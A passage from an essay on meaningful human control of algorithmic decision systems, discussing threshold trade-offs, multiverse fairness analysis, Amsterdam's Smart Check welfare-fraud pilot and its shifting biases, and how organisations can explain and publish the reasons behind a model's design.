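Flagging the extra 1,000 applications finds 100 errors and leads to 900 wrongful investigations, so it is worthwhile only if the value of finding one error exceeds the harm of nine wrongful investigations. Flagging the original 1,000 finds 300 errors and leads to 700 wrongful investigations, so the value of finding one error only has to exceed the harm of about 2.3 wrongful investigations. A city that stops at 1,000 is therefore acting as if the value of finding one error equals the harm of between 2.3 and nine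 wrongful investigations, even if nobody there has made that comparison.

The city can measure parts of V and C, such as the money it recovers and what it pays investigators, but it cannot determine from any data how many innocent families should wait for their money so that it can correct one more error.

Organisations often choose a threshold for flagging cases without calculating how they should weigh finding an error against sparing an innocent person. Software commonly flags a case when the model puts the probability of an error at 0.5 or more. If the probabilities are accurate, flagging a case with probability p makes sense when pV is greater than (1 − p)C, where V is the value of finding an error and C is the harm of flagging an innocent person. A threshold of 0.5 therefore treats V and C as equal. Other organisations flag as many cases as their staff can handle, so the staffing budget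 determines the relative weight of V and C.

### What staff see on screen

How the screen displays a score, such as the bare red number described earlier, affects how easily officials can disagree with it. The designers could also show how uncertain the score is. At the threshold that flags 1,000 applications, seven in ten flagged applicants have made no error. An official who saw that figure beside each name would probably read the files differently from one who saw the words "high risk".

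Staff also need to know which cases the software filters out. *Transparency and Accountability*, a chapter from a textbook on building systems with machine learning, mentions managers who did not know that a screening tool was automatically discarding job applicants. If the city's official sees only high-scoring files, they can clear someone whom the model wrongly flagged but will never see a file that the model should have flagged but didn't. Including a few low-scoring files would help, but it would leave less time for the others. The choice depends on how much the city values the official's judgement compared with getting through the queue quickly.

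Even a well-informed reviewer may not make up for an earlier design choice. In the health study, doctors saw information from patients' records as well as their insurance claims. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that picking patients at random within each band of scores would have produced 18.3%, while enrolling the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions would have produced 29.2%. Changing what the system predicted would have raised the share of Black patients far more than the doctors' review did.

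### Varying many choices at once

These choices also affect one another. Multiverse analysis repeats an analysis under every combination of plausible choices. Psychologists developed the method when many published findings failed to replicate. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, applied it to fairness, using US census survey data to predict whether low-income people under 65 had public health insurance. Nine design choices gave them 61,440 combinations. The choices included which racial groups to leave out of training, how to group incomes, which type of model to use and where to put the cut-off.

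They measured unfairness by how far each model departed from equalised odds. For each pair of racial groups, they compared the share of insured people whom the model correctly identified and the share of uninsured people whom it wrongly labelled as insured, and took the largest gap. The gap ranged from 0, meaning no difference, to 1, the largest possible. Accuracy ranged from 41.9% to 72.2%. Accuracy and the gap were only weakly related, and many models with similar performance had very different gaps, so a designer could often have reduced unfairness with little loss of performance.

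The full range from 0 to 1 probably exaggerates the options, though. A model that gives everyone the same answer has a gap of 0 but is useless. At the other extreme, the smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, so a handful of people could move its rate from 0 to 1. Such a small group may also help explain why the most influential choice was how the researchers divided the data into training and test cases, which few people would expect to raise an ethical question. That division accounted for 37.5% of the variation in the gap, and its combined effect with the cut-off accounted for another 31.3%.

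Simson, Pfisterer and Kern then kept the models fixed and varied only the test. They measured the gap in 28 ways, for example by grouping all minorities together or by testing only people from one region. For 94.5% of the models, the gap changed by at least 0.9 depending on the test. One fairly typical model had a gap of 0.638 on the original test and 0 on another. A dishonest developer could pick the most flattering test, which the researchers call "fairness hacking". When the city reports that its model is fair, the council should ask who chose the test and what other tests showed.

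In 2025, Simson, Draxler and colleagues produced 16,352 models by varying only four design choices, and varying four more choices about testing brought the total to 784,896 combinations. They asked volunteers on a citizen science website which options they preferred, so that developers could rule out options that most people found unacceptable. They found that the volunteers' choices could be better than practitioners' common habits.

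More recent work casts some doubt on rankings of which choices matter most, which researchers usually get by fitting a statistical model to the results of a multiverse analysis. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) shows with an invented example how such a ranking can be wrong. Switching either choice A or choice B moves accuracy by 5 percentage points, up or down depending on the other. Switching choice C always moves it by 4 points in the same direction. A and B therefore matter more, but their effects cancel out on average. Every fitted model that the researchers tried at its usual settings ranked C first, including the one that Simson, Pfisterer and Kern had used.

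Their alternative is to hold all the other choices fixed, switch one, and measure how much the result changes. They repeat this for every setting of the others and take the average:

importance of a choice = average over b of Var_j f(j, b)

Here j runs through the options for that choice, b runs through the combinations of all the other choices, and f is the result, such as accuracy. Var is the variance, a measure of spread. In the example, this gives 0.000625 for A and B and 0.0004 for C, which ranks them correctly. Rewolinski and colleagues did not rerun the health insurance study, so its ranking could still be right.

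Averages can also hide rare but serious failures. In another invented example, one design choice usually makes no difference, but it cuts accuracy by 30 points in 32 of the 4,096 combinations. That choice ranks last by average effect, even though its worst-case effect is the largest. The city could miss a failure like this if it tested each design choice separately and never tested the combination it put into service.

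### Why people don't notice that they are choosing

Passi and Barocas studied how such choices come about in practice. One of them worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a US company they call DataVector. A subsidiary they call CarCorp collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted car loans and sold these "leads" to car dealers. A manager wanted better leads so the dealers would stay with the company.

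The staff first had to decide what a good lead was. They agreed that it was someone a particular dealer would lend to, so the task became matching people with dealers. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved. The company did have credit scores for about a tenth of its leads, so the team tried to predict scores for the rest. Suppliers gave the scores as ranges with different boundaries, such as 476–525 from one and 451–500 from another. Then the business analysts mentioned that dealers were much more likely to lend to people with scores above 500. This simplified the task to predicting whether someone's score was above or below 500.

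Each step solved a practical problem, but together they changed who might get a loan. Under the matching plan, almost anyone could go to the dealer most likely to accept them. Under the new plan, people below 500 might never reach a dealer, even though some dealers may have lent to similar people before. Matching was still not clearly fairer, because it would have repeated any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions, whereas a fixed cut-off might have introduced dealers to customers they would normally have ignored.

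Nobody at CarCorp discussed the matter in these terms, though the staff argued a lot about whether the data were reliable, whether the model was accurate enough and whether to pay for more data. The model did little better than chance for people near the cut-off, and the company stopped the project after about two months. One unsuccessful project at one company can't show how common the pattern is or how the model would have affected real borrowers, but Passi and Barocas say they saw similar dynamics in several other projects there.

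The case suggests why so many design choices go unexamined. The available data often seem to settle the question, so the people involved feel they have found the only workable option. The value judgement is also spread over many small steps, and the manager who set the goal may be absent when an analyst suggests the number 500. People also rarely revisit early decisions, because they make them quickly, before anyone knows whether the project will work.

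Habit has a similar effect. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern give the example of an analyst who puts incomes on a logarithmic scale because that is common practice, without considering leaving them unchanged. People may not see other choices, such as changing a cut-off later to fit a budget, as part of the design. This makes the tracing condition harder to meet, because an engineer who kept the standard threshold of 0.5 may not know there was a choice to answer for. Rewolinski and colleagues warn that AI agents that write code introduce choices of method that analysts accept without full scrutiny, which could make this problem more common.

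## Can ethical design methods keep those choices in human hands?

Ethical design methods are supposed to prevent the kind of drift that happened at CarCorp, where a series of practical fixes changed who might get a loan. Designers who use these methods name the values at stake before they build anything, then check their choices against those values as they go.

The tracking and tracing account belongs to an approach called value-sensitive design. In this approach, designers identify the people a system will affect, including those who will never use it, and what matters to them. They then look for technical features that would protect or damage those things. In the invented city, the applicants never use the screen, but they have more at stake in what it shows than the official who does.

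### From a value to a test

A value such as equality is too vague for an engineer to build or test. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel's value hierarchy deals with this by putting norms between values and requirements. A norm tells people how to act if they hold the value. A requirement states what the system has to do to satisfy the norm, in terms that somebody can test. One branch of the city's hierarchy might look like this:

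- Value: equal treatment.
- Norm: applicants who have made no errors should not run a higher risk of investigation because of how they earn their living.
- Requirement: among error-free test applications, the share that the model flags may differ by at most 2 percentage points between seasonal workers and everyone else.

At the threshold that flags 1,000 applications, the model wrongly flags 700 of the 9,500 error-free ones. Suppose 1,000 of those 9,500 come from seasonal workers, and the model flags 150 of them, or 15%. It flags 550 of the other 8,500, or 6.5%. The gap is 8.5 percentage points, so the model fails the test. An engineer can run this test without an opinion about fairness, because other people have already made the judgements.

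The council made one of those judgements when it turned the value into the norm. Equal treatment could also have meant investigating the same share of each group, or ignoring irregular income altogether. The council chose a norm about innocent applicants because it thought wrongful investigation was the main harm. Turning the norm into a requirement took more judgement. Somebody had to pick seasonal workers as the group to compare and set the limit at 2 points, which doesn't follow from the idea of equality. The size of the test matters too, because with only 100 error-free seasonal workers in the test data, chance alone would typically move their rate by about 2.5 points, so models would pass or fail a 2-point limit largely by luck.

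A model can also meet the requirement in a way nobody wanted. The city could close the gap by flagging 13% of the innocent applicants who aren't seasonal workers, which would put more than 500 extra people through a pointless investigation. The city would notice this problem if it went back up the hierarchy and asked what the requirement is for. It could then add a second requirement, that the total number of wrongful investigations must not rise.

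Two values can also conflict. To run the test, the city has to know which applicants are seasonal workers, but it may not want to record everybody's occupation, since that intrudes on their privacy and creates a file that someone could misuse. The hierarchy shows where the two values conflict, but not which should give way. Sometimes the conflict can be avoided at a lower level of the hierarchy. The city might ask a sample of volunteers about their work and keep the answers away from the benefits office, though this would make the test less reliable.

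Other methods start from different lists of values. Aizenberg and van den Hoven start from human rights, and IEEE 7000, an engineering standard, sets out a process for bringing ethical values into system design. Whatever the list, most of the work is in translating the values into a design. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) cites a review that found eleven values recurring in writing on AI ethics, including transparency and solidarity. The terms were much more consistent across sources than their meanings or the ways proposed to put them into practice.

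### Making a design open to challenge

A hierarchy written by the city's own staff will contain the staff's own blind spots. Alfrink and colleagues want designers to make systems contestable, meaning that the people affected can challenge them and get a response, during development as well as after a decision. They reviewed research on the subject published between 2016 and 2021 and drew from it five features that a system should have and six practices for the people developing it. Here is how the city might apply them:

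| Element of the framework | What the city could do |
|---|---|
| Feature: built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour | Have an outside body run a second model on the same applications, and send disagreements to a person. |
| Feature: interactive control over decisions | Let officials correct a score, and let applicants add that their income is seasonal. |
| Feature: explanations of system behaviour | Tell applicants which entries raised their score, and why the city uses those entries. |
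| Feature: human review and intervention requests | Let applicants ask a person to reconsider an investigation. |
| Feature: tools for scrutiny by subjects or third parties | Let a claimants' union try made-up applications on the model. |
| Practice: safeguards before deployment | Assess the effects on applicants' rights before building anything. |
| Practice: agonistic development | Invite claimants to argue with the engineers about labels and thresholds. |
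| Practice: quality assurance during development | Test the model on error-free applications from seasonal workers. |
| Practice: quality assurance after deployment | Repeat the test every month on new applications. |
| Practice: risk mitigation | Keep paying applicants while an investigation is under way. |
| Practice: third-party oversight | Give the audit office access to the model and the design records. |

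"Agonistic" comes from political theory, where it describes disagreement between opponents who accept each other's right to disagree. The engineers would have to defend their choices to people with reasons to oppose those choices, rather than collect opinions to reconcile later.

Under the framework, an explanation must also do more than list influential inputs. Alfrink and colleagues draw on Sarra, a legal scholar who argues that contesting a decision means engaging with its substance. To do that, a person needs to know how the decision was made and what justifies it, and needs someone to argue with. If an official can overrule scores but never hears from applicants, the applicants still cannot contest decisions in this sense.

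Alfrink and colleagues offer the framework as a starting point for testing. It does not specify how much power a challenge should have. For example, a claimants' union may persuade the engineers to change a threshold but still have no way to stop the project.

Evidence from real systems is scarce. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, finds few independent evaluations of deployed systems in employment and welfare, despite much research and criticism. Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare model is a useful exception, because the city gave journalists several versions of the model and ran the journalists' tests on real data.

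### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. As in the invented city's system, a model scored welfare applications, and staff looked more closely at those with high scores. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives the fullest account of it.

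Under the existing procedure, caseworkers flagged suspicious applications for investigators, who could demand bank records or turn up at an applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted a model that would flag fewer people and find more real errors among them. It projected that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. Officials also knew about the national childcare benefits scandal and wanted to show that a city could do better.

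The safeguards were extensive. The team chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see how each input affects the score. It used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The team left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes that might stand in for ethnicity. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official public entry for the model, lists separate assessments of its effects on privacy and human rights. One employee would check each flag, another would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit. The city told applicants about the model on the application form and let them opt out, though nobody did (Çapkurt, 2025, *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*). Staff also had a six-question checklist to stop them from simply looking for reasons to agree with the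 model.

The team trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of them were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the wider population. The city admitted that the labels left room for subjective judgement.

### Choosing a measure of fairness

The team then had to turn "treat groups fairly" into a number. The technical audit in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* includes results for the first model that show how much depended on this step:

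| First model's results | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of every 1,000 applicants | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged, out of every 1,000 applicants | 137 | 177 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second row, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation does real damage, so the groups should carry that burden equally. They rejected the last row because they thought it mainly measured the model's efficiency. On that measure, the first model was harder on Dutch applicants.

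The city's reasons rule out the last row more clearly than the third. By the chosen measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. Among applicants who did not need investigating, they were about 70% more likely to be flagged. The figures differ because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants were labelled in the data as not needing investigation, so a smaller share could be wrongly flagged. An innocent applicant would probably care more about the second figure. Both measures express the norm that groups should share the burden of wrongful investigation, so the city can't choose between them on the basis of that norm alone.

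To test the first model in practice, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged cases, without consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one to be wrongly flagged. Men were also 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

The team ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they replace people with a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

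The engineers tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data, so that some past cases counted more than others. Among the cases labelled as worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among the remaining cases, they did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between a non-Western nationality and a faulty application, and the gap almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

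Reweighting had harmful effects that the city's chosen measure didn't capture. It widened the gap in the last row of the table. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting increased that difference too. The city had tried to correct only the biases linked to nationality.

### What the participants objected to

The people the model would score had a say through the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff first presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021, about two years into the project. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop.

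According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council had three objections. It thought that treating facts such as an applicant's year of birth as signs of risk was discriminatory. It also thought that processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregular applications was disproportionate, since it estimated that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Finally, it objected that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

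The team responded to the first objection by removing age and cutting the number of inputs. It also took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. But it didn't accept that the project should end. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the council would never have backed the idea because its members were too emotional about the benefit system. Anke van der Vliet, a council member who had campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, said the members had simply wanted to know whether the model would help or harm them.

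Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate advising the city, made a more technical objection. Reweighting might equalise the results for migrants as a whole and still leave migrant women worse off, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Each correction could hide bias against a smaller group, where it would be harder to detect. Mainly, though, he doubted that a city should use records of past behaviour to judge what its residents would do, and he suggested that it look for people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

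### The pilot and the decision to stop

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city used the reweighted model on incoming applications. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, or about 26%.

The bias came back in the opposite direction. Lighthouse Reports found that women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and that Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. It also found that applicants with children were more likely to be wrongly flagged, a disparity the city's bias analysis had not examined.

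Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly led to more investigations and was barely more likely than the old procedure to identify applications that needed investigation. Çapkurt, citing the city's final evaluation, reports that it selected such applications more effectively than caseworkers did. Openresearch.amsterdam adds that false alarms fell. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. This may partly explain the disagreement.

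Lighthouse Reports thinks the excess of false alarms had a simple cause, though the reversed bias was harder to explain. The model flagged any application scoring above 0.56. It was trained on data in which more than half the cases needed investigating, so its scores were probably too high for ordinary applicants, and a higher threshold would have helped.

Chance could explain part of the 22% difference. If half the applicants were women and half the flags were wrong, that difference would mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. A gap at least that large would occur in about one pilot in seven even if the model treated men and women exactly alike. The real numbers may have been different, but a pilot of this size could not measure bias precisely, especially for small groups.

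In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out bias. De Koning and others on the team had wanted about another year to improve the model. Members of the city council agreed with the decision the following April. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte.

### Did ethical design fail in Amsterdam?

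The methods changed the system. The Participation Council's advice led to fewer inputs, the first bias test led the engineers to reweight the data, and the pilot led the alderman to stop the project. A city that hadn't measured wrongful flags by group might still be using the model. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Amsterdam's process worked in this respect, though applicants in the pilot bore the risk of being wrongly flagged while the city tested the model.

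The methods were less useful for deciding what would count as good enough. Çapkurt, vice-chair of the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission, one of the bodies that approved the project, objects that nobody can ever exclude bias with certainty, so the questions are how much is acceptable and how to reduce it. In the value hierarchy, "no bias, with certainty" is a norm without a testable requirement, since every possible pilot would fail it. If the city had set a limit beforehand, it could have calculated how many applications the pilot needed, and the alderman could have said whether 22% was too much.

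The alderman also compared the model with an ideal rather than with the caseworkers. When the pilot ended, Amsterdam went back to a procedure that the city itself had tested and found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. There can be good reasons to hold a model to a higher standard. For instance, one faulty model affects every applicant in the same way, while caseworkers differ. But the city would need to give those reasons, and it would still have to address the caseworkers' bias.

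The process was weakest on the first choice, which problem to solve. By the time the Participation Council saw the plan, the city had spent two years on a model to find faulty applications. The elected city council learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin. City council member Elisabeth IJmker said the careful protocols had obscured political questions, such as whether profiling is justified at all. She would also have liked to discuss what else the money could buy, such as more staff to talk to residents in person. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, researcher Hilde Weerts takes a similar view of fairness methods in general. She argues that people can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred, and that it may be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

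So the methods gave people in Amsterdam good control over the model's inputs and release, but gave the people affected by the model very little control over its purpose.

### The considerations nobody thought of

The city's failure to check the results for parents illustrates a deeper objection to ethical design, that a designer can't know in advance every person, value and fact that matters to a design. Kuilman calls this the problem of relevancy, and thinks designers could know everything relevant only if the universe were calculable and they had unlimited time.

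More diligence doesn't solve the problem. If the city's designers try to check every relevant group, they can list seasonal workers, parents and people with disabilities, but they could go on dividing applicants forever, such as by whether they share a bank account or have recently left a marriage. To decide which groups to test, they already need to know what is relevant. Artificial intelligence researchers long ago named a version of this difficulty the frame problem. A reasoning machine has to ignore most facts about the world, but it can't first examine each one to see whether it is safe to ignore. Relevance also depends on who is judging. An investigator may see an applicant's third change of address as a warning sign, while the applicant sees it as the result of a housing shortage.

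This is a serious problem for meaningful human control because the tracking condition requires a system to respond to the *relevant* moral reasons. Designers who can't list those reasons can't show that the system tracks them. A value hierarchy doesn't help, since it only develops the values that somebody put at the top.

Kuilman proposes building contestability into the whole life of the system, so that other people can introduce reasons the designers missed and have the system changed accordingly. Designers then don't need complete knowledge at the start, as long as they have a reliable way to learn that they were wrong. This partly happened in Amsterdam, where the Participation Council got age removed from the inputs and the journalists' tests revealed the effect on parents.

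The effect on parents was discovered too late to change anything, though, and only because journalists asked for the data. A parent whom the model wrongly flagged could not have discovered the pattern from their own case. Challenging it therefore depends on someone outside the project who can see results for many people. Sharing that data can endanger privacy. European data protection law prevented Amsterdam from handing over individual records, so the journalists wrote the tests, the city ran them, and the journalists received only the totals. The process was slow, and the journalists had to trust the city's figures, some of which the city could not fully reproduce. Even so, Lighthouse Reports thinks the arrangement could become a model for other audits.

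Timing also matters because, as Kuilman argues, technologies become entrenched once they are in wide use. Institutions and habits form around them, and people come to regard them as a fact of life. An objection that the designers could have addressed in an afternoon in the first month may require new forms, new training and a new budget five years later. Kuilman suggests limiting the number of users as one way to slow this process. Amsterdam's short pilot had a similar advantage, as the city could return to its old procedure within weeks.

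### Ethics as cover

Critics also charge that organisations use ethics procedures to justify decisions they have already made. An organisation that wants a system can commission an impact assessment, consult the people affected, adjust a few details and then cite these steps when anyone objects. The procedures may make the system harder to oppose, because critics then have to rebut the favourable reports too. De Zwart saw something like this in Amsterdam, and told the journalists that the city had used every responsible-AI tool and had still gone ahead with a fundamentally bad idea.

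Some evidence supports this charge. The city's data protection officer, the Personal Data Commission and Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, the only body that represented welfare recipients, rejected it. The city took its advice on the inputs but not on whether to proceed. In January 2024, two months after the pilot ended, the city council abolished the Participation Council. Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) attributes this to an evaluation that found the participation system was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check. The city said it would consult representative organisations until it had a replacement.

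But Amsterdam is unlikely to have wanted the procedures only as cover. It gave the journalists its code and several versions of the model when they asked, and it tested its own caseworkers. The procedures eventually led the city to cancel a project that had taken years.

That suggests a way to tell a real procedure from one that is just for show. Before the work begins, the organisation should state which results would make it stop, who will judge them, and what happens if the people affected say no. Not every objector needs a veto, and an elected council might reasonably overrule a participation body if it does so publicly and gives its reasons. In Amsterdam, officials overruled the participation body, and the elected council heard about it when the pilot was about to start.

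A design procedure should also produce an honest account of the system. Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that publishing information makes a system transparent only if the audience can understand and use that information. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, still presents the model as better than staff at choosing whom to investigate and fairer to almost every group. It also describes the pilot as not yet evaluated and does not mention the bias found during the pilot.

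## What counts as an explanation of a design?

The people who chose a system's purpose, built it and decided that it was good enough to use had reasons for doing so, even if the reasons were poor. They can give those reasons without tracing the calculations inside the trained model. An organisation may still refuse to account for a system because the model is too complicated for anyone to understand. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, calls this a category error, because the organisation is looking for the explanation in the wrong kind of thing.

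Online advertising is one of Kroll's examples. A company often can't say why a particular person saw a particular advert, but it still spends heavily on the software because it can measure clicks and revenue. So the company understands its system in the way that matters to it, and Kroll regards its inability to explain a single advert as a design choice.

The earlier definition of a design explanation comes from three questions Kroll wants people to ask: what the designers built the system to do, how they built it, and why they built it that way. In the invented city, the answers might begin like this. The designers built the score to find benefit applications with errors. They trained a model on investigators' past findings and sent investigators the highest-scoring applications. They predicted errors of every kind because the old records didn't separate fraud from honest mistakes.

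Kroll adds some follow-up questions, such as who set the requirements and which alternatives they rejected. The most useful is whether all of the alternatives would have caused the harm or only some. If only the models that use monthly income flag too many seasonal workers, the city chose the wrong inputs. If every workable model does so, the problem is probably the labels or the decision to look for errors at all.

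On this view, a system is usually opaque to outsiders because somebody with power over it has not recorded the reasons for its design or won't share them. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) makes a related case for requiring organisations to disclose the proxies and procedures they use, because disclosure lets people challenge errors and gives organisations an incentive to understand and test their own systems.

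Kroll is too optimistic about the records, though. He writes that information about design decisions is always available, but he also concedes that badly documented projects are remarkably common and that the people who need the information generally can't get it. At CarCorp, the staff never discussed the cut-off of 500 as a decision about who should get a loan, so they had no reasons of that kind to record. Kroll would call it malpractice to put such a system into service, but that judgment assigns blame without supplying the missing explanation.

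### Publishing the design

*Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2020) turns Kroll's questions into a list of what an organisation should publish. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's design stance, which means explaining a thing's behaviour by what someone designed it to do. For example, we can explain a chair's flat seat by saying that people sit on it, without going into the physics of wood.

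Their list has three main parts: the goal, its translation into something measurable, and the measured performance. Here is what the city might publish under each, with an objection that an outsider could then raise:

| Part | What the city would publish | A possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The score should find faulty applications and save money. It should not expose innocent people to more investigations because of how they earn their living. | The city should look for people who qualify for the benefit but have never claimed it. |
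| Translation | The model predicts any error, based on investigators' past findings. Among error-free applications, the share flagged may differ by at most 2 percentage points between seasonal workers and everyone else. | Investigators found more errors among the people they already suspected. |
| Performance | Of 1,000 test applications that the model flagged, 300 contained errors. It flagged 15% of the error-free applications from seasonal workers and 6.5% of the others. | The model fails the city's own 2-point limit. |

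Loi and colleagues want organisations to state their choices openly enough for other people to dispute them, and don't expect the published reasons to convince everyone. Their main example is a stadium whose owners are considering face recognition at the gates to keep out terrorists. If the supplier trains the system to make as few mistakes as possible, it treats turning away an innocent fan as just as bad as admitting a terrorist. A security expert would probably object, but only if the supplier had disclosed the choice.

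The goal also matters for meaningful human control. Loi and colleagues point out that the people who build a system and those who deploy it should share the same goal. Otherwise the system doesn't respond to the reasons of the people who are supposed to control it. If the head of the benefits office wants to catch fraud and the engineers have built a model to catch errors, publishing the goal would give both a chance to notice the mismatch.

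Loi and colleagues use "design publicity" to mean publishing these three parts together with proof of consistency, which shows that the organisation applies the same rules to everyone. Without that proof, the city could publish a good account of its model and then secretly remove councillors' relatives from the list of cases to investigate. Loi and colleagues cite technical methods for proving that a program followed fixed rules even when nobody can read the rules. Retraining the model makes consistency harder to maintain, because two identical applications may get different scores in March and April. Loi and colleagues want organisations to announce such changes and justify them by a considerable improvement in performance.

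Amsterdam's public entry for Smart Check, which leaves out the bias found in the pilot, would fail on performance.

### What an explanation of one decision leaves out

Much technical research tries to explain the results of trained models. According to Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, most of it aims to help people assess whether an automated decision is justified. Loi and colleagues argue that explanations of single decisions can't help people do this. They focus on counterfactual explanations, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have changed the result. For example, the city might tell an applicant that investigators would not have received her file if her income had changed twice last year instead of six times.

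The applicant still doesn't learn why the city counts changes of income at all. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) adds that this kind of explanation moves responsibility from the designers to the people affected. She learns how to avoid an investigation next year, perhaps by finding steadier work, and the city doesn't have to defend its rule.

Some faults also can't be seen in a single case. The city could give a true explanation to each of the 700 applicants its model wrongly flags, and none of them would learn from it that innocent seasonal workers ran more than twice the usual risk of being flagged. Similarly, a patient who missed out on extra care because of the health software could have learned, correctly, that their predicted costs were low, without learning that the software was racially biased.

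An explanation of a single decision can make a system look unfair when its designers were trying to make it fairer. Suppose the city sets a higher threshold for seasonal workers so that innocent people in both groups run the same risk of being investigated. An office worker might then learn that she would not have been investigated if she had been a seasonal worker, which sounds like plain discrimination. She needs the figures for both groups to judge the policy fairly, though she may still object to separate thresholds after seeing them.

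Explanations of single decisions still have their uses, as Loi and colleagues accept. If the city has mistyped an applicant's income, she needs an explanation of the decision about her, and statistics about 10,000 other people won't help her.

### Why are these the rules?

The city could replace its model with a points formula that anyone can read. Selbst and Barocas argue that this would solve only one of two problems. The formula would not be inscrutable, because people could follow its rules, but it could still be nonintuitive, because they might not see why the rules should work. If it gave three points for every change of address, anyone could check the total without knowing what moving house has to do with errors on a form.

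People usually deal with this by intuition, which sometimes works very well. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. Anyone who knew a little about asthma could tell that something was wrong. These patients watched their breathing and went to hospital earlier, where they got faster and more intensive treatment, so more of them survived. But if the model had linked survival to skin cancer instead, a doctor would have had no obvious reason to believe or dismiss the link.

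Such strange results are a large part of machine learning's value, since it can find patterns that people would never have thought of. If the city accepted only rules that made intuitive sense, it would throw out some good ones and keep some bad ones that happened to fit its prejudices. Selbst and Barocas therefore want to know how the rules came about. An outsider needs to learn what values and constraints shaped the project, how these affected the model, and how the organisation uses the results.

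How the results are used matters because the same model can serve different policies. Selbst and Barocas cite a Chicago police list of the 400 people most likely to be involved in violent crime. The city asked for funding by saying it would offer these people more social services, but it only put them under surveillance. Nobody could have discovered this by studying how the model ranked people.

Selbst and Barocas also imagine a lawsuit over a lender's model that uses social media data and disadvantages Black applicants. In court, a lawyer asks the lead engineer what social media has to do with repaying a loan. The engineer can only answer that the two are connected in the data. With records of the model's development, the engineer might have a much better answer. The records might show that the team tested the model with and without the social media data and found that including them reduced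 the racial disparity, or that more obvious facts about the applicants would have worked equally well but were too expensive to collect.

The test results would be a strong defence. The expense is a weaker one, and Selbst and Barocas think a court would have to weigh it case by case. Without records, the court may never hear either argument, though Selbst and Barocas don't claim that records would settle every dispute.

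### True reasons and good reasons

The engineer could also have made up an explanation. People tend to befriend people like themselves, so perhaps someone whose friends have bad credit is a bad risk too. This sounds plausible, but the engineer would know that it might have little to do with the real pattern in the data. Selbst and Barocas found that such stories come easily and can be just as convincing in reverse. They both remembered the model that used snow to tell wolves from huskies, but until they looked it up, they disagreed about which animal had been standing in the snow.

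Explaining a design choice means saying what led people to make it, while justifying it means showing that there were good reasons for it. This matches Veluwenkamp's distinction between motivating and normative reasons. Kroll's last question needs some care because "Why did you build it that way?" can be a request for either one. An organisation can answer with a history of the choice or a defence of it, and may not say which it is giving.

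Suppose the city chose to predict all errors because the investigators' old files had a single box marked "error found", and separating fraud from honest mistakes would have meant rereading thousands of files. This explains the choice, but whether it also justifies it depends on how much the rereading would have cost and how much the choice harmed honest applicants.

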